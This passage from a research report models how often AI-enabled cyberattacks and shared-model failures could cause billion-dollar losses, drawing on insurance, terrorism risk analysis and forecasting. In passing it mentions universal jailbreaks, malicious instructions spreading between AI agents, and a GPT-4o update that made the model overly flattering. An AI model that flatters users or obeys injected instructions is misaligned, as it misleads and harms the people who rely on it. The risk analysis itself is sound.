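Extreme answers matter in the final mixture. If eight of nine experts expect an uplift of 2 and the ninth expects 100, the mean is almost 13, which is far from anyone's view. The 90th percentile is 100, because the ninth expert holds 11% of the probability. With two more experts who say 2, that share falls to 9% and the 90th percentile drops to 2. Because the percentile depends so much on which experts are included, the individual answers should be printed beside it.

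Equal weights also give a careless answer as much influence as a careful one. One remedy is to weight each expert by past accuracy. Jackson and colleagues discuss Bayesian model averaging, a similar method that weights whole models by how well they have predicted. Weather forecasters have used it to get narrower ranges that are still reliable. But weather models can be tested every day, whereas nobody has a track record on catastrophic AI misuse. Experts' accuracy on smaller questions, such as next year's count of ransomware victims, would be some guide.

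Simulated experts also have the problem of shared ignorance. Five specialists simulated by one language model draw on the same training data, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people with separate careers. A mixture of human and simulated experts should therefore give the five simulated ones a combined weight closer to that of one expert. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because the tool that estimates the danger is built in the same way as the systems being assessed.

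### Reading the family at $1 billion

At $1 billion, an analyst using the invented family could report at least 90% confidence that attacks doing this much damage occur no more often than 0.142 times a year, or about once in seven years. The median is about once in 23 years and the mean about once in 15. Someone who needs one number for the coming year would take the mean. American nuclear regulators also use means. Under NRC guidance quoted by EPRI, the analyst carries the uncertainties through the calculation, then uses the mean of the resulting distribution for the initial comparison with a safety guideline.

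With no uplift, the same two tails would give a mean of about 0.018, so AI accounts for about 0.048 of the 0.066 mean. That 0.048 is an average over very different possibilities, including a 40% probability that AI adds nothing.

California's Senate Bill 53 uses the same damage figure but defines catastrophic risk more narrowly. The law counts property damage or loss from a single incident (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The running example counts every economic loss, and a blackout can cost $1 billion in lost business while damaging very little property. A fall in a company's share price does not count under the law either, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*.

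The legal definition also requires that a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, contribute materially to the harm. For cyberattacks, the model must act without "meaningful human oversight", as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. The definition might therefore exclude attacks in which criminals direct each stage and use AI as an assistant. The family of curves includes those attacks, as well as attacks that involve no AI. It also pools the effects of all AI systems, whereas the law deals with the risk from one developer's model.

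The definition also sets no frequency threshold. It requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material", and a court or regulator would have to decide whether one event in 15 years, or one in 150 years, meets that description. The curves can inform that decision only after someone excludes from them the attacks that the law does not cover.

The 90% confidence also depends on the choice of the six curves. The NRC distinguishes uncertainty about a model's parameters, uncertainty about the model itself, and uncertainty about what the model leaves out. The invented family varies two parameters, but all six curves assume that losses follow a power law and that attacks arrive independently at a constant rate, and none includes an uplift above ten. Moving 2% of the probability to an uplift of 30 would raise the mean at $1 billion from 0.066 to 0.076 but leave the 90% reading at 0.142.

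## What if many incidents share one AI model?

All six curves in the family assume that attacks arrive independently, which becomes doubtful when many people rely on the same AI system. A new release of a model that attackers share can raise the rates of many attacks at once, and a single flaw in a model that victims share can harm hundreds of organisations in the same week. Either way, the worst years can get much worse while the long-run average stays the same.

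### When attackers share a model

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a release can raise the risk through new capabilities alone, even if the model has no defect, and gives Anthropic's Mythos as an example. One way new capabilities raise the risk is by making attacks cheaper. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* quotes William Altman of CyberCube, who says that ransomware used to require a team, and that the cost of paying the team limited how many attacks were worth running. A model that replaces the team removes this cost for every gang with access to the model.

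Imagine 40 regions like the one in the running example, each with 0.225 large attacks a year. Together they have nine a year on average, with a standard deviation of three if the attacks are independent. Now suppose that one year in ten brings a release that triples the rate in every region, and that the ordinary rate is low enough to keep the average at nine. Ordinary years then have 7.5 attacks on average and release years have 22.5. The standard deviation rises to 5.4, and the chance of 20 or more attacks in a year rises from 0.1% to about 7%. (This is a real change in the rates, unlike the analyst's shared ignorance about uplift.)

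Within a release year the attacks are still separate, since different gangs choose different targets at different times. But the higher attack rate may outlast that year. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, or ban criminals' accounts, whereas nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. An analyst might therefore do better to assume that a release raises the attack rate until defenders adapt, rather than for a single year.

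### When victims share a model

Suppose 1,000 organisations in the region use the same AI agent, and each has a 1% chance of a serious incident in a year. If the incidents are independent, the yearly count averages 10 with a standard deviation of about 3, and a year with 100 incidents is practically impossible.

Now let a flaw in the shared agent appear with a chance of 2% a year. When it does, each organisation's chance of an incident rises to 30%. Lowering the ordinary chance to 0.41% keeps the average the same:

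0.98 × 0.41% + 0.02 × 30% = 1%

The count still averages 10, but its standard deviation is now about 42, and the chance of 100 or more incidents is 2%. The average is not typical of any year, because ordinary years have about four incidents and a year with the flaw has about 300.

There is a 67% chance that 20 years pass without the flaw. An analyst with a record of those years would estimate an average of four incidents a year instead of ten, and would see no sign of a connection between them.

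A larger pool of customers doesn't help much either. If incidents are independent, the standard deviation is 31% of the average for 1,000 organisations and 10% for 10,000, which is why insurers like large pools. With the shared flaw, the standard deviation is more than four times the average for both pool sizes.

### One event or 300?

The shape of the risk curve depends on how the analyst counts the incidents, as it did with the attacks on water systems in July 2026. If each incident costs $5 million, a year in which a flaw in the shared model leads to about 300 incidents costs about $1.5 billion.

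| | Each incident is an event | All incidents from the flaw are one event |
|---|---|---|
| Events of $5 million or more, per year | 10 | about 4 |
| Events of $1 billion or more, per year | 0 | 0.02 |
| Chance that the year's total reaches $1 billion | 2% | 2% |
| Expected annual loss | $50 million | $50 million |

Counting the incidents as one event rather than separately changes the frequency curve and the insurers' single-event curve, but not the curve for yearly totals. The running example leaves out events below $100 million, so the 300 incidents would not appear on its curve if they were counted separately. Counting them as one event would raise the baseline frequency at $1 billion from 0.014 to 0.034 a year, or from about once in 70 years to once in 29.

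The example counts campaigns, so the 300 incidents are one event if a single attacker exploits the flaw. If 30 gangs exploit it separately, the incidents count as 30 events of about $50 million each, all below the threshold. To capture shared flaws, an analyst should also report yearly totals, or group incidents by cause as well as by attacker.

Insurance contracts have the same ambiguity. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan note that losses from a fault in a professional firm's AI system could count as one claim, with a single limit and deductible, or as many. Suppose a firm's faulty AI system costs 300 clients $80,000 each, and its policy has a per-claim deductible of $100,000 and a per-claim limit of $10 million. The insurer pays $10 million if the losses count as one claim of $24 million, but nothing if they count as 300 claims, because each is smaller than the deductible.

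### Common-shock models

The example with the flawed agent is a simple common-shock model. Bank risk analysts use such models for events that affect several parts of a bank together. *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* (2009) gives a standard version, in which each part has its own independent incidents plus some from a shared source. If shared shocks arrive λ times a year, and each shock hits organisation i with probability pᵢ, the covariance between the yearly counts of organisations i and j is

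λ pᵢ pⱼ

With λ = 0.02 and both probabilities at 0.3, this is 0.0018. Dividing by the variance of each count, which is about 0.01, gives a correlation of 0.18. (It is 0.17 if no organisation can have more than one incident a year, as in the example.)

Flaws with the same low correlation can have very different worst years, because a correlation coefficient summarises all years in one number. The three invented flaws below all give an average of 10 incidents, a standard deviation of 42 and a correlation of 0.17, on a scale where 1 means that two counts always move together.

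| Chance of the flaw, per year | Share of organisations hit | Average incidents in other years | Chance of 100 or more incidents | Chance of 500 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 18% | 0 | 5.5% | practically nil |
| 2% | 30% | 4 | 2% | practically nil |
| 0.2% | 90% | 8 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

An insurer that could survive 300 claims but not 900 would need to know which row applies, and it can't determine that from the correlation. Estimating the correlation from past incidents adds another problem, because the estimate will be close to zero if the record contains no flaw year. It is safer to model the shared cause directly, by estimating how often it occurs, how many organisations it affects and how much it costs each of them.

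The second of these questions is hard to answer for cyber risks. *Index insurance under demand and solvency constraints* (2025) notes that mapping the links between policyholders may be hopeless. The paper instead leaves the links out and adds one extra heavy-tailed loss for all claims that arrive together. Adding 0.02 events a year to the running example's curve was a cruder version of this.

Sharing losses can make members of a pool less likely to run out of money even when one shock hits them all. *Linear Risk Sharing in Community-Based Insurance* (2026) finds that this holds under certain conditions in a pool where the shock hits some members harder than others. Sharing helps because it smooths out members' separate losses, but not the shock.

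### Do AI systems fail together?

Organisations that use the same model share its flaws, and those that use different models may share some flaws too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

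Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. This suggests that competition may not produce variety, since most customers want the most accurate models.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people who make mistakes would also tend to choose those. A mistake in the answer key would have a similar effect, because models that gave the right answer would all appear to make the same error.

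*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research typically found for human forecasters. If three forecasters are equally accurate, averaging their answers cuts the typical error by 42% when their errors are independent, by 32% when the correlation is 0.2, and by only 8% at the models' average correlation of 0.77. But the human figures come from different questions, and an event that nobody could foresee makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction, so the choice of questions may explain part of the difference.

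Smaller studies found similar patterns. In *ADAGE* (2026), a test of reasoning by analogy, models that got a question wrong tended to choose the same wrong option. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models about 300 writing systems, and their errors were biased in nearly the same directions.

None of these studies tested security flaws. Two models that misremember the same fact may not be vulnerable to the same attack. Trout and colleagues describe more direct evidence, including "universal jailbreaks", which get past the safeguards of many models, and malicious instructions that spread from one AI agent to another. So far researchers have only demonstrated such attacks, and none has caused a major loss.

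### Is a monoculture always worse?

Economists and philosophers call it an algorithmic monoculture when everyone relies on the same algorithm. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the idea to a 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan. They showed that an algorithm can look like the best choice to each user and still leave society worse off than a variety of less accurate judgements would, because its users all make the same mistakes.

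Kim and colleagues tested a version of this with simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers choosing at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates whom careful human recruiters would also have turned down.

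In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture makes it more likely that everyone rejects the same person. They also warn against a quick analogy with farming, where planting a single species increases the risk that the whole crop fails. But they write about decisions such as hiring and lending, so their doubts don't carry over directly to outages and attacks.

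*Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) models farms that follow AI advice on fertiliser. The shared harm in the model rises with the square of the farms' total excess or shortfall. If 100 farms each misjudge by one tonne in random directions, their errors mostly cancel and the total is typically off by about 10 tonnes. If they all misjudge in the same direction, the total is off by 100 tonnes and the harm is 100 times as great.

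Infrastructure failures are partly like this. Incident response firms were already turning victims away in October 2026, so incidents that happen at the same time may cost more in total than they would if they happened separately. The $1.5 billion in the example doesn't include any such extra cost.

The AI market is concentrated enough for shared models to matter. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for over 80% of deployments, and that three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing services on which AI agents run. Organisations that use different models may therefore still run them in the same data centre.

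### The CrowdStrike outage

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 is the best recent measure of how much harm a failure in shared software can cause. CSIS treats it as the precedent for a defect in a widely used AI model.

The outage shows that one supplier's mistake can stop thousands of unrelated organisations at once. But wide reach isn't enough for a catastrophe. Duration matters as much, and most systems were working again within 12 hours. If 300 organisations each lose $50,000 an hour, they lose $180 million in 12 hours and $1.5 billion in 100 hours.

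A fault in an AI model might last longer than a computer crash because it can be harder to notice. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes a badly calibrated AI camera on a production line that could pass thousands of defective products before anyone checks. Trout and colleagues report that OpenAI took about a week in 2025 to withdraw an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering.

Recovery also depends on where the model runs. The Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for insurance actuaries, quotes an expert who compares a hosted model to a store. If the store closes, every customer goes without until it reopens. Downloading a model with a hidden flaw is more like bringing home a faulty product, which stays there until the owner replaces it. An outage of a hosted model is therefore likely to be sudden and short, while a flaw in a downloaded model could cause incidents for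 months.

Outright compromises have been small so far. According to Guy Carpenter (2024), a December 2022 attack on PyTorch, a popular library for building AI models, led to at least 2,300 malicious downloads.

CSIS also argues that cyber losses are easier to contain than AI losses, because a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others with the same software. NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage weaken this argument, since both hit many companies through software they shared. AI probably differs from other shared software only in degree.

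### Insurers' exclusions

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a supplier's failure that causes a thousand losses at once (Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*). Both could total $500 million, if each of the thousand losses were $500,000. But a policy limit caps what an insurer pays for one company's loss, while insurers often don't know how many of their customers depend on the same model.

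Many insurers have responded by preparing to exclude AI. In January 2026 ISO, a Verisk subsidiary that drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability insurance. Lyons reports that the broadest removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes the other two as narrower, with one applying only to advertising and personal injury claims and the other to products and completed work.

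CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that asked state regulators in 2026 for permission to use AI exclusions, and cites a report that regulators approved over 80% of requests. Insurers that get permission don't have to use the exclusions, however. AIG said it had no plans to use its own, and a lawyer told Jergler that nobody will know how widely insurers apply the new wording until policies come up for renewal.

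Some exclusions fit the problem better than others. W. R. Berkley proposed excluding claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which would remove cover for isolated mistakes as well as shared failures. Chubb covers some AI risks but excludes "widespread" incidents in which one model's failure affects many clients, according to the Marketing AI Institute. Chubb's exclusion removes the common shock but still leaves separate incidents covered, and an insurer can pool those. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, said that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

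Some insurers sell cover for AI failures. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) examined 26 insurance products and exclusions and found none that publicly covered one model's failure across many insurers' customers. Catastrophe bonds, which pay insurers from investors' money after a defined disaster, could take on some of this risk, but there is no agreed trigger for payment. An outage at an AI company may be a poor trigger because it might cause few insured losses, while a serious flaw might cause many without any outage.

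Trout and colleagues report that insurers currently rely on exclusions and on coverage limits in the tens of millions of dollars. Several of these researchers, including Trout, work for a company that insures AI agents, so they have an interest in persuading the industry to offer more cover. But Anthropic, an AI developer, also warned in its share prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

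Exclusions change who pays for an incident but not how much damage it does. As they spread, the curve for insured losses will fall while the curve for total losses does not change, and an analyst who relies on claims records could mistake that fall for a reduction in risk. A sudden withdrawal of cover could also add to the damage. Trout and colleagues suggest that a disaster with $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost GDP if it set off an economic slowdown and insurers then stopped offering cover, as they did for terrorism after the September 2001 attacks.

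### Diversity, patches and limits on use

One reply is that the AI market is less uniform than its concentration suggests. Trout and colleagues note that each large provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses, and that most developers of AI applications keep a backup from another provider. Suppose the 1,000 organisations in the example divide equally among three models, each with an independent 2% chance of a flaw each year. The average stays at 10 incidents, but the chance of 250 or more falls from 2% to less than one in 100,000, because all three models would have to fail in the same year. Smaller disasters become more common, since the chance of at least one flaw rises to almost 6%.

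This benefit disappears quickly if the models share flaws. If half of each model's 2% comes from a flaw common to all three, the chance of 250 or more incidents is still about 1%. The research on correlated errors gives reason to expect some overlap but doesn't show how much. Buying from several vendors may not help at all, because their products may run on the same underlying model, as *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out. A backup helps only if someone notices that the main model has failed.

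Patching instead takes advantage of the shared model, because a provider's fix to a hosted model can benefit all its users at once. Trout and colleagues add that companies replace so much AI software every few months that hidden flaws have less time to build up. But attackers have also become faster. CSIS cites an estimate by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation fell from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026. Updates can also cause the shared failure, as CrowdStrike's did. Releasing each update to a small share of users first would limit the damage, but it would leave the others exposed to the old flaw for longer.

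Limiting what AI agents may do reduces the number of victims of a shared flaw, even when nobody knows in advance what the flaw will be. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* describes the programmer Simon Willison's rule that an agent is vulnerable to data theft if it has access to private data, reads untrusted material and can communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, whichever model the agent uses. Trout and colleagues also propose automatic circuit breakers that would isolate large groups of agents when they behave abnormally, as stock exchanges do when they halt trading. Existing safeguards, such as caps on how often a customer can call a model, mainly help individual companies manage their own traffic.

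The covariance formula gives a reason to favour such limits. Halving the frequency of shared flaws halves the covariance between two organisations, but halving the chance that a flaw harms each of them cuts it to a quarter. Either measure reduces the average number of incidents the flaw causes from six a year to three. Halving the frequency leaves a 1% chance of a year with 300 incidents, while halving the chance of harm leaves a 2% chance of a year with 150.

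## Is there a frequency to estimate when attackers adapt and AI keeps improving?

A limit on what AI agents may do lowers the risk curve only if attackers don't find another way in. Unlike earthquakes, which strike strong and weak buildings alike, attackers look at a target's defences before they choose it. They copy methods that have paid off for others, and they stop when the police get close. AI also keeps changing what they can do. The constant attack rate in the running example leaves all of this out, and some risk analysts argue that no such rate exists.

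### The objection from terrorism

The argument began in the years after September 2001, when American government laboratories proposed analysing terrorism with methods developed for reactor accidents. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, where threat is the probability of an attack and vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds. SaferAI's formula, which multiplies attackers, attempts, success and damage, has the same form.

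In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) objected that the formula ignores correlations between its three factors. Cox also argued that analysts can get wrong answers if they guess the probability of an intelligent opponent's actions without modelling how the opponent pursues its goals.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argued that estimating the likelihood of an attack can change that likelihood. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and a terrorist learns the ranking. The terrorist avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they will probably fail. That leaves the middle one, so the attack ranked most likely now has a probability of zero.

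Keeping the ranking secret doesn't solve the problem, as another of their examples shows. A terrorist can attempt attack A, which has a 30% chance of success, or attack B, which has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts the deaths at either to 200,000. Since B gives the terrorist a better chance of success, a conventional analysis recommends putting all the protection on B's target.

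Now suppose the terrorist can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, and then the terrorist carries it out. Otherwise the terrorist tries A. The expected numbers of lives saved are

B defended heavily: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

both defended lightly: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

Splitting the protection is now better, although the defender knows no more than before. Brown and Cox also consider a terrorist who can investigate both attacks and chooses A if both would work. Their figures imply these expected deaths.

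| What the terrorist can find out | Chance of a successful attack | Deaths with B heavily defended | Deaths with both lightly defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 72% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work | 72% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox say the defender's risk is lowest in the last case, because a terrorist who learns that neither attack would work doesn't attack. But every attack in that case succeeds, so a successful attack is more likely than when the terrorist knows nothing. AI agents that cheaply probe hundreds of networks could give attackers this kind of knowledge. Damaging attacks could then become more frequent even if attackers made fewer attempts and had no better exploits.

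The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepts threat, vulnerability and consequence as a way to organise the problem, but rejects multiplying them to calculate the risk of terrorism. The committee thought well of DHS's models of floods, earthquakes and hurricanes, which analysts had checked against real events, but found no such tests of the terrorism models. The review also quotes a 1976 warning by Rasmussen, who had directed the Reactor Safety Study, that the study's assumption of random failures is "surely not valid" for deliberate human action.

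The objection is weaker when there are many attackers. Hundreds of ransomware gangs choosing among thousands of firms may produce a fairly steady total number of attacks, even though each gang adapts. There is no such total to rely on when one government is deciding whether to black out a rival's grid. Brown and Cox cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which found that experts' probabilities for the actions of foreign leaders and combatants tended to be slightly less useful than random guesses. Most of the risk that Halstead and Righetti's experts saw in worms depends on a similar judgement about how willing the most capable states are to use them.

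### Stating the policy and the date

One reply is to state the conditions under which the curve applies. The frequency of $1 billion attacks has no single value if it depends on what utilities do, but it may have one for 2027 if we assume that utilities keep their present defences and no developer openly releases a more capable model. Kaplan and Garrick's thought experiment would then be to rerun that year many times, letting attackers respond to the defences they find, and count the attacks. A different policy would have its own family of curves.

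This settles what the frequency means, but estimating it is still difficult. Records show how attackers behaved under past policies, so a curve for a new policy requires guessing how they will react. Suppose attackers make ten attempts a year on a region's utilities, five against each of two groups, and one attempt in ten succeeds. New defences cut the success rate against one group to one in 50. If attackers carry on as before, successful attacks fall from 1 a year to 0.6. If they direct all ten attempts at the other group, there is still 1 successful attack a year.

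Past success rates can also mislead a defender about where the greater weakness is. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, 46% of type A attacks succeeded and only 11% of type B, even though both elite and ordinary attackers did better with B. Elite attackers succeeded in 50% of their A attacks and 91% of their B attacks, while ordinary attackers succeeded in 5% and 10%. The overall rate for B was low because ordinary attackers made almost all of the B attempts. If the defender strengthens A and attackers move to B, both groups will succeed about twice as often. A record of cyberattacks that doesn't separate skilled gangs from amateurs could mislead an analyst in the same way.

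### Modelling what attackers choose

In Cox's alternative, a two-level model, the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then picks the defence that leaves the least damage. The National Research Council recommended that DHS explore such models, along with Bayesian methods that update the probability of an attack as analysts observe attackers' behaviour.

Insurers already use a model of this type. RMS built its terrorism model on game theory, the mathematics of opponents who anticipate each other. Ten years after the 2001 attacks, RMS described the model's results as "highly consistent" with the attacks and plots that had followed, though it was judging its own product.

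Such models are most useful against the objection when the attackers' aims are clear. A gang that wants money will probably move to wherever the returns are higher. It is harder to say what a state would gain from a blackout, and a model of rational choice would have missed most of NotPetya's damage, which fell far outside the country its makers targeted.

When the defender doesn't know what the attacker can find out, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the least bad worst case. In the table, this means defending both targets lightly, which limits expected deaths to at most 144,000 instead of 342,000. A family of curves could include the same three cases and give each a probability. An analyst who was 90% sure that the terrorist could learn nothing, and split the remaining 10% equally between the other two cases, would defend B. The choice between the two methods depends on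 how much the analyst trusts the 90% estimate.

### A rate that rises with AI

Drift in AI capability is easier to handle, because a Poisson process can have a rate that changes over time. If today's rate is λ₀ and it doubles every six months, the rate t years from now is λ₀ × 4ᵗ. The expected number of attacks in the coming year is the area under this rising rate:

∫₀¹ λ₀ 4ᵗ dt = λ₀ × (4 − 1) / ln 4 ≈ 2.16 λ₀

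The expected number of attacks over the coming year is therefore 2.16 times what it would be if today's rate held all year. If today's rate of $1 billion attacks is 0.066 per year, the expected number is about 0.14. The yearly number still follows a Poisson distribution, as long as the attacks are independent and the analyst knows how the rate will change over the year.

If attacks grew at the same pace over the past year, there were only about 0.54 λ₀ of them, a quarter of the number expected in the coming year. An analyst who projects last year's count forward will therefore underestimate the coming year's attacks by a factor of four.

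The pace of growth is uncertain, and this uncertainty matters more over longer periods. The table shows the average rate over each period as a multiple of today's rate.

| Time for the rate to double | Next three months | Next year | Next two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.44 | 5.41 | 46 |
| 6 months | 1.20 | 2.16 | 5.41 |
| 12 months | 1.09 | 1.44 | 2.16 |

The results from the fastest and slowest growth rates differ by about a third over three months and by a factor of 21 over two years. A short horizon therefore limits the error from drift, which suits an insurer that can change its prices every year. It is less useful to a water company choosing controllers that will run for 20 years. For long-term decisions, the National Research Council favours planning to recover from many kinds of disruption over predicting particular attacks.

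A changing rate also makes a single long-run frequency less informative. In *Some limitations of frequency as a component of risk*, Cox points out that the less frequent of two equally severe events is not always preferable. Suppose one pump fails exactly every ten years and another fails at random, every 12.5 years on average. The second pump fails less often, but it has a 51% chance of failing at least once in the first nine years, when the other cannot fail.

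### Attacks that come in clusters

A successful attack can also lead to others, because other gangs copy the method or use what the first one stole, as happened with the leaked tools behind the two worms of 2017. Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet (2023), in *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation*, describe this with a Hawkes process, in which every attack temporarily raises the rate of further attacks. In its simplest form, the rate at time t is

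λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ m e^(−δ(t − Tᵢ))

Here λ₀ is the background rate, the sum covers all past attacks at times Tᵢ, m is the jump in the rate after each attack, and δ sets how quickly the jump fades. Each attack directly triggers m/δ others on average. If m/δ is 0.5, an original attack leads on average to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 attacks, including itself. If m/δ is above 1, the number of attacks can grow without limit.

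Suppose m/δ is 0.5 in the running example, so that half of the 0.225 large attacks a year are copies. The average rate stays the same, but the chance of a decade with no large attack rises from 11% to about 32%, and decades with at least one have more on average. Copying also makes the yearly rate more uncertain. If the region's four recorded attacks were two originals with one copy each, the 90% interval for the rate widens from 0.08–0.42 to about 0.06–0.55.

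*An expansion formula for Hawkes processes and application to cyber-insurance derivatives* (2021) warns that assuming a Poisson process may underestimate cyber risk for this reason. In this example, the Poisson model would get the average right but underestimate the worst years. The effect is stronger for some kinds of cyber incident than others, according to *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*.

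Attacks can also cluster without copying, for example when several gangs exploit the same newly published flaw. Boumezoued and colleagues add a term for such flaws to their model. In a simulation where the true value of m/δ was 0.71, the estimate was 0.69 with this term and 1.04 without it. The higher estimate wrongly implied runaway growth.

Attack counts may not reveal which explanation is right. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) notes that counts in successive periods are correlated in Hawkes processes and also in Cox processes, where a common factor changes the rate. The distinction matters to defenders because, if attacks prompt copycat attacks and m/δ is 0.5, preventing one attack also prevents another on average, whereas if a new AI model has raised the rate for everyone, preventing one leaves the others as likely as before.

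Defenders also respond to a wave of attacks. Boumezoued and colleagues model this as a second phase, in which patches and other measures reduce the spread. But they fitted only the first phase to data and used hypothetical scenarios for the second, so the model doesn't show how quickly a real wave would end.

### Testing a curve

The usual test is a backtest, in which an analyst fits the model to earlier years, forecasts a later one, and compares the forecast with what happened. Over many such tests, about nine in ten of the model's 90% intervals should contain the outcome.

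One forecast of a yearly count looks likely to be far too low for 2026, though it covers published software flaws rather than attacks. In February, FIRST, an association of security response teams, predicted a median of 59,427 flaws for the year, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673. Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) reports that the same method was off by 7.48% for 2025. By 5 December, the monthly counts in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* added up to 109,348. If December continues at November's pace, the year will end at about 124,000, which is more than twice the median and above the interval.

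One miss doesn't refute a 90% interval, and FIRST had good reason to make its interval wide. A Poisson process with a known rate of 59,427 a year would have a 90% interval of only about 59,000 to 59,800, so almost all the uncertainty was about the rate. But the large error for 2026 could not have been predicted from the small one for 2025.

*Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes the same problem in a system for forecasting political crises. Simple models that relied on recent events came close to the system's target of 80% accuracy. However, a model that only repeats the recent past misses the start of every new conflict and the end of every existing one.

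Re-estimating helped only briefly. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, fitted a new model to data up to the end of April and predicted 65,632 flaws for the year. The actual count was 1.28 times the new forecast in May, 2.2 times in August and 3.1 times in November, because the model assumed that April's conditions would persist. An analyst can't re-estimate the rate of $100 million attacks every month, because a region might have only one in four years.

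Gamblin, a member of FIRST's forecasting team, attributed most of the early excess to two organisations that had begun cataloguing many more flaws. In May, the excess looked more like a change in record-keeping than a change in danger. Gamblin also gives the original forecast as 43,757, well below the median in Infosecurity Magazine. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) repeats the 46% excess calculated from this lower figure. In a less extreme year, the choice between the two figures could decide whether the forecast passed, so testers should choose one in advance.

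A fair test also needs a scoring rule that rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance, and the score is the probability they gave to the outcome that occurs. Announcing 70% scores 0.58 on average, but announcing 100% scores 0.7. Under a *proper* scoring rule, as *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) explains, forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe.

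Forecasters can apply such a rule to a single point on the curve. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, includes a question about whether an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion in a G20 country would be "widely attributed to an AI cyberattack" before 2025. The cost and date are reasonably clear, but people could disagree about the attribution.

Tests of cyber forecasts have had mixed results. *Cyber Risk Taxonomies* (2024) tested whether sorting incidents by type improves forecasts. The types helped in modelling how often incidents happen, but the forecasts of loss size were unsatisfactory and often no better than those from random categories. Bonhomme (2026), in *Modeling Sparse and Bursty Vulnerability Sightings*, tried to forecast public signs of interest in individual flaws, such as the appearance of sample attack code. Some models gave implausibly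 wide intervals or predicted negative counts. Forecasts were steadier with weekly totals.

### Why the far tail resists testing

Suppose one analyst puts the frequency of $10 billion attacks in a region at 0.01 a year, and another puts it at 0.001. After t years without such an attack, the evidence favours the lower estimate by a factor of e^(0.009t). That factor reaches 20 to 1 after 333 years. A single attack would favour the higher estimate by about ten to one, but even if that estimate is right, the average wait for an attack is a century.

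Combining 40 similar regions would shorten the 333 years to about eight if their attacks were independent. But regions share software and attackers, so their bad years tend to coincide. AI is also changing so quickly that the rate being tested would change long before the eight years ended.

Analysts can test the curve at lower damage, where there are more events, but a good fit there is only weak evidence about the tail. In the running example, the curves for the possible tail indices all start from the same frequency at $100 million and differ only at higher damage, so analysts can't use counts at $100 million to tell which index is right.

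## Why does the frequency layer break down for loss of control?

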